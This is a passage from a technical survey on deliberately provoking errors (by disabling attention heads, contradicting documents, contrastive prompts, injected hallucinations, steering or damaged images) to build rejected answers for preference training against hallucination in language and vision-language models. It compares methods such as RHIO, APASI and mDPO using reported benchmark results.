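The 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 gives a fairer comparison because it could already handle the format. DPO on the original data raised its scores from 31.5 and 20.9 to 37.1 and 21.2, and the full method raised them to 42.1 and 25.1. The full method's advantage over DPO shrank to 5.0 and 3.9 points, although this model trained for one pass through the data instead of four. VLind-Bench covers only 302 situations, so differences of this size could be partly chance.

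### Disabling the heads that copy from documents

Many text models answer questions from documents that a search system has put in the prompt. Like the model with the bear, they can neglect the documents and answer from stored knowledge. In *Improving Contextual Faithfulness of Large Language Models via Retrieval Heads-Induced Optimization*, Huang, Feng and colleagues (2025) present RHIO, a method that provokes such errors by stopping the model from copying from the documents. Deleting the documents would also provoke these errors, but RHIO leaves them in the prompt.

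RHIO works on attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens into the prediction of the next one. Some heads, called retrieval heads, specialise in copying. To find them, researchers plant a fact in a long irrelevant text and ask the model for it. While the model writes the answer, they check whether each head attends most strongly to the token that the model is copying. A head's score is the share of the planted fact that it copies in this way, averaged over many tests. Huang and colleagues then set to zero the attention weights of the 100 highest-scoring heads, about a tenth of the heads in Llama-2-7B.

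Faithfulness here is the average share of sentences in an answer that an automatic checker judges the documents to support. In the chat version of Llama-2-7B, disabling the retrieval heads cut faithfulness from 80.1% to 35.9%, while disabling 100 random non-retrieval heads cut it only to 77.1%. In the 13-billion-parameter model, faithfulness fell from 80.1% to 41.1% without the retrieval heads and to 75.1% without the random ones. In the 70-billion-parameter model, disabling random heads made no difference. The errors therefore come mainly from losing the retrieval heads rather than from general damage to the network.

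Huang and colleagues also examined whether the induced errors resemble natural ones. They took 50 unfaithful answers from the intact 7-billion-parameter model and sorted them by hand into three types. "Fabricated" errors have no basis in the documents. "Incomplete" errors start from something in the documents and fill in the rest from memory. "Inconsistent" errors contradict the documents, often by combining separate ones wrongly. The induced errors had a similar mix, with incomplete errors the most common and fabricated ones next. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because both sets could have similar proportions of these broad types and still concern different questions and facts.

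A training experiment by Huang and colleagues gives better support. They generated errors from the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models and trained each model on each set. Both models became more faithful when trained on their own errors than on the other's. The two models belong to the same family and differ mainly in size, so even errors from a closely related model were a poorer match. Errors that a stronger model made by swapping names or relationships in correct answers barely helped. Errors produced by asking the model to write an unfaithful answer helped less than those produced by disabling its heads.

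Disabling 100 heads gave better training data than disabling 50, but disabling 150 gave worse data, which Huang and colleagues attribute to less coherent answers.

### Separating the parts of RHIO

RHIO uses its bad answers very differently from DPO. Huang and colleagues put one special marker before each faithful answer and another before each unfaithful one, and train the model to reproduce both:

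−log p(faithful answer | faithful marker, question, documents) − log p(unfaithful answer | unfaithful marker, question, documents)

The loss never pushes any answer's probability down, so likelihood displacement isn't a concern. The model learns to write bad answers when given the unfaithful marker, and users get good answers because the system always supplies the faithful one. A second step runs the model with each marker and subtracts some of the unfaithful prediction from the faithful one, using the same formula as visual contrastive decoding with α = 0.2.

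Average faithfulness across five sets of questions shows how much each step contributes.

| Method | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the faithful answers | 72.98 | 74.40 |
| Markers and unfaithful answers added | 80.03 | 80.42 |
| Contrastive decoding added | 82.35 | 83.77 |

For the smaller model, about 7 of the 9.4 points came from training on the unfaithful answers and the rest from decoding. The faithful answers were the same in every row, so the unfaithful answers contribute something that SFT lacks. It is less certain what the model learned from the markers, because Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct generated the faithful answers and the damaged Llama-2 generated the unfaithful ones. The markers may partly distinguish a stronger model's answers from a weaker model's.

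Although RHIO made answers more faithful, the smaller model's answers on one of the five question sets covered only 42.1% of the reference claims, compared with 47.9% with SFT. A model can raise its share of supported sentences by saying less, much as a captioning model can avoid hallucinations by naming fewer objects. But human raters who compared answers from the larger models gave RHIO 3.8 out of 5 for completeness and SFT 3.2, so omission is unlikely to explain all of the gain in faithfulness.

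### Disabled heads with DPO

*From Interpretability to Performance* (Ma and Okazaki, 2026) presents RetMask, which trains a model with standard DPO. The chosen answer comes from the intact model, and the rejected answer comes from the same model with its retrieval heads disabled. Using one model for both answers removes the difference in authorship that complicates RHIO. Ma and Okazaki tested the trained models on HELMET, a benchmark of tasks with long inputs.

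With inputs of 128,000 tokens, training raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 46.40 to 48.68, a gain of 2.28 points. Using rejected answers from a model with other heads disabled gave 47.19, and using rejected answers from a smaller model gave 47.53. Ranking the model's own ordinary answers by quality gave 46.05, slightly worse than no training. Other kinds of bad answers therefore produced roughly a third to a half of the gain, and the rest depended on disabling the right heads.

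RetMask's training prompts averaged only 64 tokens, so most of them can't have contained a long document. The model still improved at tasks such as citing passages (from 3.09 to 5.25) and ranking them (from 13.73 to 18.16). It could hardly have done this by memorising which facts to avoid, so RetMask is better evidence than any of the NaPO results that training changed how the model uses its input.

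The gains were smaller on Qwen3-8B, a newer model, which improved from 44.73 to 45.62 at the same length. Disabling random heads did slightly better at that length, with 45.86, but clearly worse at shorter lengths. Ma and Okazaki attribute the difference between models to Llama-3.1 concentrating copying in fewer heads, which makes the contrast sharper when those heads are disabled.

Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) returned the method to images in *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, locating the heads that link a phrase to a region of a picture. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, disabling 20 of these heads cut accuracy at locating a described object from 86.2% to 7.5%, while disabling 20 random heads lowered it by only 0.1 points. They then trained with DPO on 6,000 pairs, using answers from the model with these heads disabled as the rejected ones. Accuracy rose by an average of only 0.78 points across three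 benchmarks, though this was more than when random heads were disabled to produce the rejected answers.

Finding the component responsible for a skill makes it easy to provoke failures, as the loss of almost 80 points shows. But training the intact model against those failures raised the score by less than one point, because a model that already answers most questions correctly rarely makes them.

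### A document that contradicts what the model knows

In the methods so far, the model answers from stored knowledge because it can't see or copy the evidence. In *Context-DPO*, Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024) leave the evidence fully readable but make it contradict what the model knows. They took facts from Wikidata, a public database, had GPT-4 write passages containing them, and then swapped in false details. In one example, the altered passages describe the English footballer Bobby Moore as an American and name Željko Komšić as head of state of the United States. The question is who leads the country Moore is a citizen of. The chosen answer follows the passages and ends with Komšić, while the rejected answer follows the real facts and ends with Charles III.

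These rejected answers are not strictly elicited negatives, because Bi and colleagues built both answers from sentence templates without checking that the model being trained would have made that particular mistake. But models do often answer from memory in this setting. On questions that depended on a single altered fact, Qwen2-7B-Instruct gave the document's answer 24.0% of the time and the real-world answer 43.3%.

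After DPO, it gave the document's answer 74.3% of the time, compared with only 24.8% after SFT on the same chosen answers. The other three models showed similar gaps. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for example, rose from 35.8% to 69.7% with DPO but only to 36.9% with SFT. This looks like much stronger evidence for the value of rejected answers than the VLind-Bench results, but the SFT runs may have trained too little to be a fair baseline. SFT barely changed any model's scores, which is surprising when every training answer followed the document.

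Every rejected answer in this dataset is true in the real world, so a model could lower the loss by learning to reject well-known facts, whatever the document contains. To check for this, Bi and colleagues tested the trained models without documents on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Scores changed little. Qwen2-7B went from 42.84 to 42.98 on the main measure, and Mistral-7B had the largest drop, from 54.69 to 52.67. This rules out widespread damage to factual knowledge. Asking the training questions again without their documents would have been a more direct test, because those questions cover the facts the models were trained to reject.

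### When is stored knowledge the right source?

Bi and colleagues found that newer and larger models tended to follow altered documents less often. Llama-2-7B gave the document's answer to 61.5% of the single-fact questions, and GPT-4o to 12.1%. The researchers interpret this as worsening faithfulness. But if a search returns a false page about the US president, a reader who wants the truth is better off with a model that doesn't repeat it. If the page reports a real change of president since the model's training, the reader needs the model to follow the page. Both pages contradict the model's memory, and a dataset that always treats the document's answer as correct can't teach the model to tell them apart.

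Images raise the same difficulty, because a prior is often useful evidence. Suppose 90% of photographed bears are brown and 10% are white, and the details visible in a blurry photograph are twice as likely if the bear is white than if it is brown. "Brown" is still the better answer, with a probability of 82%.

Suppose that the model and the chosen answers already follow these correct probabilities, and that the rejected answers follow the 90–10 prior. In the ideal target for DPO that Pan and colleagues derived, the evidence from the photograph then counts twice if β = 1, and eleven times if β = 0.1, the value in the NaPO experiments. With β = 0.1, the target gives "white" a probability of 99.6%. Real training moves toward that target but stops far short of it. Elicited negatives make sense as a correction for a model that relies too heavily on its prior, but they can make a well-balanced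 model worse.

Zhang and colleagues end by asking whether bias is always harmful, without answering. One practical answer is to state in the prompt which source the model should follow. Lee and colleagues do this in VLind-Bench by instructing the model to forget real-world common sense and follow the picture. Another is to vary the evidence during training. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) presents each question in four versions: with no added context, with a misleading hint, with a correct hint, and with an irrelevant hint. The misleading and correct hints match in style and apparent confidence, so a model that always follows its context fails when the hint is misleading, and one that always ignores context gains nothing from the correct hint.

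Sometimes the model should abstain instead of answering from either the context or its stored knowledge. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) pairs each question with one context that contains enough information to answer it and another that doesn't. The model should abstain in the second case, and an answer from stored knowledge counts as "leakage". This standard suits a lawyer who asks what a particular contract requires, since a plausible answer from memory could be about some other contract. It is much less suitable for general questions, because the model may be able to answer from memory even when the search failed to find the answer.

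## Can instructions or changes to internal activations provoke the bias instead?

Developers can also leave the evidence intact and push the model toward the error. *RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023), short for reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation, does this with two prompts that can differ in a single word. Both prompts contain the same conversation, stopped just before the assistant replies, and a short description in parentheses that calls the coming reply harmless in one version and harmful in the other. The model continues both. Training then pairs the two replies with the original conversation, using the "harmless" one as the chosen answer and the "harmful" one as the rejected answer. A user's mistaken opinion can similarly provoke agreement without openly asking for a bad answer.

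### Two prompts, one word apart

Yang, Klein and colleagues say that the replies should differ as much as possible in the target trait, and that the prompts should otherwise look as alike as possible so that the replies differ in little else. They advise developers to put more effort into keeping the prompts alike.

The target that Pan and colleagues derived for DPO shows why both criteria matter. RLCD instead trains a separate reward model and then uses reinforcement learning, but its target is the same if the reward model fits the pairs perfectly, because each answer's reward is then log(π_w / π_l) plus a constant. Suppose half of the model's ordinary replies are harmless, and the two prompts change that share to 75% and 25%. SFT on the "harmless" replies would have a target of 75%. With β = 1, training on the pairs has a target of 90%, because the effects of both prompts add up. Accidental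 differences grow in the same way. If 60% of the chosen replies open with an apology, compared with 40% of the rejected ones and 50% normally, the target becomes 69%.

The labels come from the prompts, so no one has to score individual answers. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), the main alternative at the time, the model wrote two replies to the same prompt and a model judged which was better. The two replies were often similar in quality. In one conversation, a user wanted to call someone an offensive name, and both RLAIF replies offered to help, but the judge still gave one a 58% chance of being better. RLCD's pairs differed more clearly, although its labels could also be wrong if the model ignored the instruction.

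The experiments used LLaMA-7B, a 2023 model that had not been trained as an assistant. For each result below, people compared 200 pairs of replies on a scale where 4.5 is a tie and higher scores favour RLCD. The second column gives the size of the model that generated the training data.

| RLCD compared with | Data written by | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Story outlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF | 7B | 5.62 | 5.88 | 5.97 |
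| SFT on the chosen replies | 7B | 4.51 | 5.73 | 5.67 |
| RLAIF | 30B | 4.71 | 4.51 | 4.76 |
| SFT on the chosen replies | 30B | 4.80 | 5.72 | 5.78 |

On harmlessness, people saw almost no benefit from the smaller model's provoked replies, though GPT-4 preferred RLCD to SFT in 69.7% of cases. RLCD's advantage in helpfulness is larger but harder to interpret, because RLCD also used reinforcement learning while the baseline used SFT. The advantage may also partly reflect longer answers. When asked what Thomas Edison invented, the SFT model answered "The light bulb", while the RLCD model wrote five sentences.

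RLCD's lead over RLAIF depended on weak judges. When LLaMA-7B relabelled RLCD's pairs, GPT-4 preferred the original method on harmlessness in 86.0% of comparisons. With LLaMA-30B writing and relabelling the data, that share fell to 54.6%, and for story outlines GPT-4 preferred the relabelled version. Current models are much better judges than either, so skipping the scoring step is now a better reason to use RLCD than avoiding bad labels.

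### Telling a reasoning model to hallucinate

*Seeing Through the Chain* combines an instruction with a damaged image. The researchers fine-tune a reasoning model on its own reasoning, with the least informative 10% of tokens removed. They then collect preference data on 20,000 questions about images. A stronger model, Qwen3-VL-30B, corrects the reasoning for the chosen answer, and the researchers add a reference answer.

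Each chosen answer has three rejected ones. The model writes one normally, one with 30% of the image masked, and one under a misleading prompt. This prompt tells it to focus on its language prior, "intentionally introduce hallucinations" and ignore the image when necessary. The loss also includes a term that discourages lowering the chosen answer's probability below its starting point, which should limit likelihood displacement.

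Across five reasoning models, the share of captions with a hallucinated object fell by 1.7 to 5.4 percentage points, and accuracy on the hardest POPE questions rose by 0.4 to 2.2 points. The drop in hallucinated captions was largest for Orsta-R1, which the researchers used to test the parts of the method. In the table, lower is better.

| Training of Orsta-R1 | Captions with a hallucinated object (%) | Object mentions that are wrong (%) | Sentences with a hallucination (%) |
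|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7 | 8.5 | 30.6 |
| Shortened reasoning only | 39.7 | 7.7 | 29.2 |
| Full method without provoked answers | 37.0 | 7.9 | 28.4 |
| Full method | 35.3 | 6.9 | 26.3 |

The provoked answers account for 1.7 points of the 5.4-point improvement in the first column and about half of the improvement in the last. But the first column covers only 300 images, so 1.7 points is five captions. Removing the provoked answers also removes two-thirds of the rejected answers, and the researchers didn't add ordinary ones to make up the difference.

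This ablation removes the masked images and the misleading prompt together. The results don't separate their effects, so the prompt could account for all of the benefit or none of it.

### Planting one error in a good answer

Telling a model to hallucinate gives developers little control over where the errors appear or what else changes. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces APASI, a method that instead keeps most of the answer fixed. The model describes an image, and this description becomes the chosen answer even if it contains mistakes. The rejected answer is a copy in which about a fifth of the sentences, usually just one, describe something that is not in the image.

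The researchers choose the absent object by counting which objects appear together across all of the model's descriptions. They pick one that often accompanies the objects in this description but doesn't appear in it. They hide the image, give the model the text so far and an opening such as "There is a table", and let it finish the sentence. In a description of a man holding a kite, the model wrote that the table was nearby, "possibly for holding the kite or other items".

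APASI's design follows patterns in LLaVA-1.5-7B's natural errors. Of the objects the model hallucinated, 67.9% were among the five that most often appear with an object actually in the image. Its errors also came late in its descriptions. Deleting the fifth sentence of each description lowered the share with a hallucination from 51.0% to 37.0%, while deleting the first lowered it only to 49.8%. APASI therefore replaces later sentences more often and never replaces the first.

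These pairs differ from freely generated ones in length, fluency and where errors occur. APASI keeps the number of sentences the same, so only the length of the replacement can vary, while freely generated answers can have any length. A free answer is fluent throughout because the model writes each word after seeing everything before it. APASI's new sentence also fits the text before it, but later sentences may refer to something the replacement removed. The error APASI adds is in a known place, whereas errors can appear anywhere in a free answer.

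The two answers are identical up to the replaced sentence, so the words before it have the same log-ratios in both and cancel in the DPO margin. Only the replaced sentence and what follows it can affect the update. If both answers were generated freely, every difference in wording would contribute, whether or not it related to the image. As with POVID, the drawback is that so much overlap may lead to likelihood displacement.

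Lu and colleagues tested several ways of making the replacement. Lower CHAIR scores mean fewer hallucinated objects.

| Rejected answers | CHAIR_S | CHAIR_i |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 51.0 | 13.7 |
| APASI | 38.1 | 9.2 |
| Random absent object | 44.4 | 12.2 |
| Single words swapped, not sentences | 49.6 | 13.5 |
| Model continues without a suggested object | 66.7 | 21.0 |

Swapping single words produced absurd sentences, such as one about a man holding a car by its long streamers, and training against them barely helped. A model learns little from rejecting a sentence to which it already assigns very low probability.

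In the last row, where no object was suggested, hiding the image often failed to provoke an error because the earlier sentences had already described the picture. In the kite example, the model still correctly wrote about the kite. Training on these pairs made hallucinations more common than before, probably because the chosen answers are the model's own uncorrected descriptions. A chosen sentence may therefore contain an invented object while the rejected one is accurate. In APASI, the researchers supply the wrong object and the model makes it sound plausible, so the result isn't simply what the model would say without the image.

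The amount of error also matters. Replacing 60% of the sentences left CHAIR_S at 46.4, compared with 38.1 when replacing 20%. This seems to contradict RLCD's advice to maximise contrast, but RLCD needed a large contrast to be confident about which answer was better. APASI adds a known error, so it can use pairs that are harder to tell apart. (Yang, Klein and colleagues anticipated this, suggesting closer pairs where accurate labels are available.)

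APASI also worked on a newer model, Qwen2-VL-7B, lowering CHAIR_S from 44.4 to 23.8. After training, removing the image changed LLaVA-1.5's word predictions more than before, which suggests that it relied on the image more. However, the researchers made this comparison on each model's own descriptions, which differ in content.

Lu and colleagues argue that bad prompts and corrupted images don't reproduce real hallucinations, but they never test this directly. They compare APASI with STIC, an earlier method that provokes errors with misleading questions and corrupted images, but only on three general benchmarks. APASI's basic version did better on two and worse on the third. *Mitigating Low-Level Visual Hallucinations Requires Self-Awareness* (2025) uses a similar form of editing, masking parts of a good answer and having the model fill them in without the image.

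Nam and Jeong (2026), in *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs*, repeat the objection that answers edited to insert errors are off-policy. Their prompt instead steers the model toward the evidence by listing objects likely to be in the picture. A much larger model then picks the best and worst of several answers. On Object HalBench, this method cut the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers that contained a hallucination from 51.3% to 4.0%, compared with 31.6% for POVID. The larger model's judgement could explain much of that difference, so the result doesn't show that provoking errors is the wrong approach.

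### Adding a direction to the activations

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour without changing its prompt or weights. At each layer, the model represents every token as a list of numbers, called activations. Researchers look for a direction in the activations that corresponds to a behaviour, then add it to them while the model runs.

*OPIUM* (2026) gives a standard recipe. Researchers collect N pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair (x⁺) encouraging the behaviour and the other (x⁻) discouraging it. They record the activations h at one layer on the last token of each prompt and average the differences:

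v = (1/N) · Σ [ h(x⁺) − h(x⁻) ]

Averaging removes much of what is specific to individual prompts. The researchers then replace h(x) with h(x) + α · v, where α sets the strength. A positive α pushes the model toward the behaviour, and a negative α pushes it away.

Developers could use steering at two stages of preference training. They could steer the model while it writes the rejected answer, then turn steering off for training. The loss would then contain the ordinary probability π_θ(y_l | x), as it does for other elicited negatives. Or they could take a rejected answer from an existing dataset and steer the model while computing that answer's probability. The loss would then contain π_θ(y_l | x, αv), and steering would affect what the model learns from the answer without changing its text.

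There is little direct evidence on using steering to generate negatives. The closest experiments, RHIO and RetMask, disable attention heads instead of adding a direction to the activations. They show that internal changes can provoke useful errors, but nobody seems to have compared steered negatives with ordinary ones while keeping the chosen answers the same.

### Steering while computing the loss

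There is more evidence on steering during training. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, use it to stop models from learning unwanted traits. If steering already makes a model cheerful while it trains on cheerful answers, its weights don't have to change as much in that direction. Once the steering is removed, the model should be less cheerful than after ordinary training.

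The paper expresses this using the ideal result of preference training, which is the starting model's probabilities multiplied by a factor for each rewarded trait. Steering toward a trait temporarily supplies its factor, so training doesn't need to add it. In a controlled test, the researchers planted traits, including a habit of working goblins into explanations, in about 5% of the training data. Steering during training substantially reduced these traits, as did several other methods.

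A harder test used Dolci, an open dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs. In some pairs, the chosen answer complies with a harmful request and the rejected answer refuses. After DPO on Dolci, models refused fewer harmful requests, and Bhalla and colleagues tried to reverse this.

They first steered the model while computing the probability of the chosen answers. They generally strengthen a trait by steering against it, so that the weights must change more to compensate. This worked poorly, and when they later added the refusal direction at different strengths, it had less effect on the trained model than on the original. Recalculating the direction from the trained model reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

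Steering the rejected answers toward refusal worked better and preserved more of the direction's effect. The researchers attribute this to the different incentives the two approaches create. When the data favours compliance but the steering is meant to strengthen refusal, training can lower the loss by making the model less sensitive to the steering. When steering instead accounts for the refusal in a rejected answer, weakening the model's own tendency to refuse does less to lower the loss.

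This explanation fits the results but is tentative, because the researchers changed both the answer they steered and the purpose of the steering. Their best method was reward shaping, which adjusts the loss directly using a score for the trait. It gave the most consistent results across four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

The finding is also weak evidence on whether steering can produce good elicited negatives. The rejected answers came from a fixed dataset, and the most important ones were refusals that the researchers wanted to protect. In an elicited pair, however, the rejected answer contains the error that training should remove. Steering toward that error while computing the loss could therefore make training less effective, because the model might learn to avoid the error only when steered.

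### A default or a performance?

A model that answers "brown" without seeing the polar bear is probably giving its default answer. If it can see the bear and is told to hallucinate, it might answer "purple". That answer could depend on recognising that the bear is white, since the model has to avoid the correct colour. Training against "purple" would then do little to reduce the model's bias towards "brown".

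The ideal target for DPO leads to the same conclusion. It lowers the probability of answers that the instruction made much more likely. If the model almost never gives those answers without the instruction, making them even rarer has almost no effect on ordinary use.

In one of RLCD's examples, the model seems to be acting out harmfulness. In the conversation about the offensive name, the "harmful" reply urges the user to go ahead "even though there's absolutely no justification for the claim". The model's ordinary replies were also bad, but they only suggested posting a tweet or choosing a more general insult. One example doesn't show how common such exaggeration is, and it may matter less for harmfulness than for hallucination. Training against an exaggerated harmful reply may still teach the model to avoid harmful advice, but an invented purple bear doesn't show which colours the model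 gets wrong by default.

For factual errors, the available evidence suggests that provoking the mistake works better than asking for it. Huang and colleagues found that requesting unfaithful answers produced less useful training data than disabling the attention heads that copy from documents. APASI's results with word swaps suggest that training on implausible errors has little benefit, even when the label is certainly correct.

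Steering doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) derives its steering directions from answers a model wrote under instructions that encouraged a trait and instructions that suppressed it. A direction made this way for hallucination could represent pretending to be wrong instead of being wrong. Researchers could build the direction from the model's natural errors and correct answers instead, but they would first have to find those errors, and eliciting them was supposed to make that search unnecessary.

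## Does the model learn to look at the evidence or only to prefer one text?

Each training pair contains a preferred text and a rejected text, regardless of how developers provoke the error. If the rejected text is recognisable by its wording, the model can lower the loss by learning to avoid that wording, without using the picture.

Elicited negatives carry a particular risk of teaching the model to prefer certain answers without looking at the evidence. A model that can't see the photograph gives the typical answer, so the typical answer is usually the rejected one. If a dataset contains many photographs of polar bears with "brown" as the rejected answer, and many of green bananas with "yellow", the model could lower its loss on most pairs by learning a general preference for unusual answers. It would then be wrong about most of the bears and bananas that users photograph.

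### Training with the images removed

The best-known evidence of such an unconditional preference is the control experiment by Wang and colleagues, in which training worked about as well with every image removed. They trained Bunny-v1.0-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on pairs from Silkie, a dataset of answers by 12 vision-language models. Because the answers came from so many models, style alone may often have identified the better one. Wang and colleagues tested the trained model on MMHalBench, where GPT-4 grades answers about images from 0 to 6.

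However, DPO with images raised the score only from 2.11 to 2.28, so there was little improvement that could have come from the images. MMHalBench also has just 96 questions, and Wang and colleagues ran the control on one small model.

The control also doesn't show that the trained model ignores pictures when it answers. Preference pairs can teach a useful habit, such as leaving out doubtful details, through text alone, without making the model worse at reading images. Wang and colleagues suggest that DPO can make a model more likely to ignore the image, but they illustrate this only with individual answers.

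### Comparing two images instead of two answers

Their remedy, mDPO, adds a loss that keeps the answer fixed and changes the image. Here m is the intact image, m̃ is a damaged copy and x is the question alone. In this notation, the DPO loss is

−log σ( β [ log( π_θ(y_w | m, x) / π_ref(y_w | m, x) ) − log( π_θ(y_l | m, x) / π_ref(y_l | m, x) ) ] )

and the image-preference loss is

−log σ( β [ log( π_θ(y_w | m, x) / π_ref(y_w | m, x) ) − log( π_θ(y_w | m̃, x) / π_ref(y_w | m̃, x) ) ] )

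The second formula contains the chosen answer twice and omits the rejected one, so a preference for the chosen answer's wording affects both log-ratios and largely cancels.

Suppose "white" and "brown" are the only possible answers, and the untrained model gives "white" a probability of 60% with the intact picture and 10% with the damaged one. Multiplying the odds of "white" by 10 raises these probabilities to 94% and 53%. The table shows how several such changes affect each loss when β = 0.1.

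| Change in the odds of "white" | DPO loss | Image-preference loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 10 times higher with either picture | 0.585 | 0.756 |
| 10 times lower with either picture | 0.815 | 0.660 |
| 10 times higher with the intact picture only | 0.585 | 0.671 |
| 10 times lower with the damaged picture only | 0.693 | 0.589 |

The second row shows an unconditional preference for "white". This preference lowers the DPO loss, and a stronger one could bring that loss close to zero. But it raises the image-preference loss, because "white" gains more where it started out less likely.

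The cancellation isn't perfect, as the third row shows. Making "white" less likely with either picture lowers the image-preference loss a little, although in this example it can never bring it below 0.653. mDPO guards against this with a third loss, called an anchor:

−log σ( β log( π_θ(y_w | m, x) / π_ref(y_w | m, x) ) − δ )

The constant δ is normally 0. The anchor loss rises whenever the chosen answer becomes less likely than it was before training. In the third row it rises by about 0.08, which outweighs the 0.03 saved on the image-preference loss. The anchor also helps against likelihood displacement, because the DPO loss can be the same whether the chosen answer's log-ratio is +5 or −5, while the anchor loss is 0.474 at +5 and 0.974 at −5. But the anchor is only one term in the total loss, so it discourages a fall in the chosen answer's probability without ruling it out.

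The image-preference loss also measures changes from the reference model, not the final probabilities, and the reference model's probabilities can be in the wrong order to begin with. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Symmetrical Visual Contrastive Optimization*, gave a vision-language model 1,000 captions, each with a matching picture, a contradictory picture or no picture. On average, the captions were most probable with no picture and least probable with the matching one. Training could therefore lower the loss substantially and still leave a caption more probable with the wrong picture than with the right one.

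### What each part of mDPO contributes

Wang and colleagues removed the two added losses separately. The table shows the results for Bunny.

| Training | MMHalBench score | MMHalBench answers with a hallucination (%) | Object HalBench answers with a hallucination (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.11 | 58 | 43.0 |
| DPO | 2.28 | 56 | 44.3 |
| DPO and anchor | 2.36 | 53 | 40.3 |
| DPO and image preference | 2.50 | 48 | 34.3 |
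| All three (mDPO) | 2.96 | 42 | 27.0 |

Image preference alone helped more than the anchor alone, but together they raised the MMHalBench score by 0.68, over twice the sum of their separate gains. This may be because, without an anchor, training can lower the image-preference loss partly by making correct answers less likely (see the third row of the earlier table).

Almost half of that gain came from the 12 questions with a false premise, where the average rose from 1.50 to 4.17. Noticing a false premise requires checking the picture, but a model that only disputed questions more often would also score higher. Some of the fall in hallucinations may also reflect shorter or more cautious descriptions. On another benchmark, AMBER, Bunny mentioned 74.1% of the real objects with DPO but 67.4% with mDPO.

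Other groups have had mixed results with mDPO. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with each method on the same 21,400 examples. mDPO was more accurate on AMBER's questions about objects, attributes and relations (80.6% against 71.3%), but its descriptions on Object HalBench contained hallucinations more often (19.9% against 12.9%). In the NaPO experiments, mDPO also left both VLind-Bench scores near zero.

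### Image-DPO and its controls

Luo, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs*, go further and drop the comparison between answers altogether. Their method, Image-DPO, trains only on the comparison between images. (The loss they print omits the logarithms, but their derivation includes them.)

The model being trained proposes changes to photographs, image generators make those changes, and the model writes questions and answers about the new pictures. The researchers then damage each picture by blurring it, pixelating it or replacing one object. They trained LLaVA-1.5 on 800,000 of the resulting pairs.

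They also built ViLP, a benchmark that makes text shortcuts easy to spot. Each of its 300 questions comes with three generated pictures, one showing the typical answer and two showing unusual ones. For example, a question may state that violins usually have four strings, then ask how many are on the violin in a picture that shows three. A model that had learned to favour unusual answers would do better on the unusual pictures and worse on the typical ones. After Image-DPO, LLaVA-1.5-7B improved on both, from 29.67% to 34.17% on the unusual pictures and from 71.33% to 75.00% on the typical ones. This is better evidence that the model reads the image than a lower hallucination rate would be, although most answers about the unusual pictures were still wrong.

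Two controls tested whether the gain came from the new data instead of the new loss. The first, Text-DPO, used the same process as Image-DPO to generate questions and pictures but compared two answers to each intact picture. The second was a version of Text-DPO that compared two answers to each picture damaged as in Image-DPO. The ViLP columns cover only the unusual pictures, with and without the misleading statement before the question.

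| Training of LLaVA-1.5-7B | ViLP with statement | ViLP without statement | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.67 | 37.67 | 31.1 |
| Text-DPO | 31.34 | 37.83 | not given |
| Text-DPO on damaged pictures | 31.00 | 37.50 | 30.3 |
| Image-DPO | 34.17 | 39.33 | 32.3 |

Exposure to damaged pictures wasn't enough to produce the gain. Ordinary Text-DPO is a fairer comparison than the second control, which kept the answers written for the intact pictures and so trained the model to describe details that were no longer visible. Image-DPO beat Text-DPO by 2.83 points, or 17 of 600 answers, which is encouraging but small.

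Another model, Cambrian-8B, improved much more, from 8.67% to 20.83%. But before training, it failed to give the required one-word answer in 62% of cases, and its score would have been 47.92% if its longer correct answers had counted. Learning the format could therefore explain the entire gain.

In a later test, comparing images alone did worse than DPO. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies*, replaced the DPO loss with the image-preference loss, and the average across five benchmarks fell by 1.97 points with wholly synthetic negative images and by 0.56 points with carefully edited ones. They blame the prompt-only terms, which don't cancel when the images differ, a flaw that POVID's loss shares. But the experiment can't isolate the effect of these terms, because changing the loss also changed what the model was learning to distinguish. Luo and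 colleagues get around the flaw by minimising an upper bound on the original loss.

### Several wrong images at once

A single damaged image tests only one kind of difference. In *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) compare the right image with several wrong ones. If r₀ is the log-ratio of the chosen answer with the right image and rᵢ is its log-ratio with wrong image i, the loss is

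log( 1 + Σᵢ exp( β [ rᵢ − r₀ ] ) )

With one wrong image, this loss is the same as mDPO's image-preference loss. With more, it gives the most weight to the images that most favour the answer. Li and colleagues combine it with ordinary DPO and use three undamaged photographs from MSCOCO as the wrong images. A small auxiliary network breaks down the differences between each candidate and the right image, and a selection step favours photographs that differ from the right image and from one another in varied ways.

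| Training | Average improvement, LLaVA-1.5-7B (%) | Average improvement, Qwen2.5-VL-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 21.1 | 3.9 |
| mDPO | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| Three random photographs | 22.2 | −0.4 |
| Three selected photographs | 30.1 | 5.4 |

DPO alone produced most of the improvement. Adding random photographs raised the result by about one point for LLaVA and lowered it by about four for Qwen. The averages also exaggerate the differences, since over a third of the 30.1% average improvement comes from one HallusionBench score that doubled from 12.3. On MMVP, which tests fine visual distinctions, LLaVA scored 63.00% with selected photographs and 62.66% with DPO alone.

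The poor result for mDPO may partly reflect its settings. Li and colleagues ran mDPO at its original β of 0.1, but used 0.5 for their own method after finding that it worked badly at 0.1. In their tests, performance peaked with three wrong images, and using five lowered the HallusionBench score.

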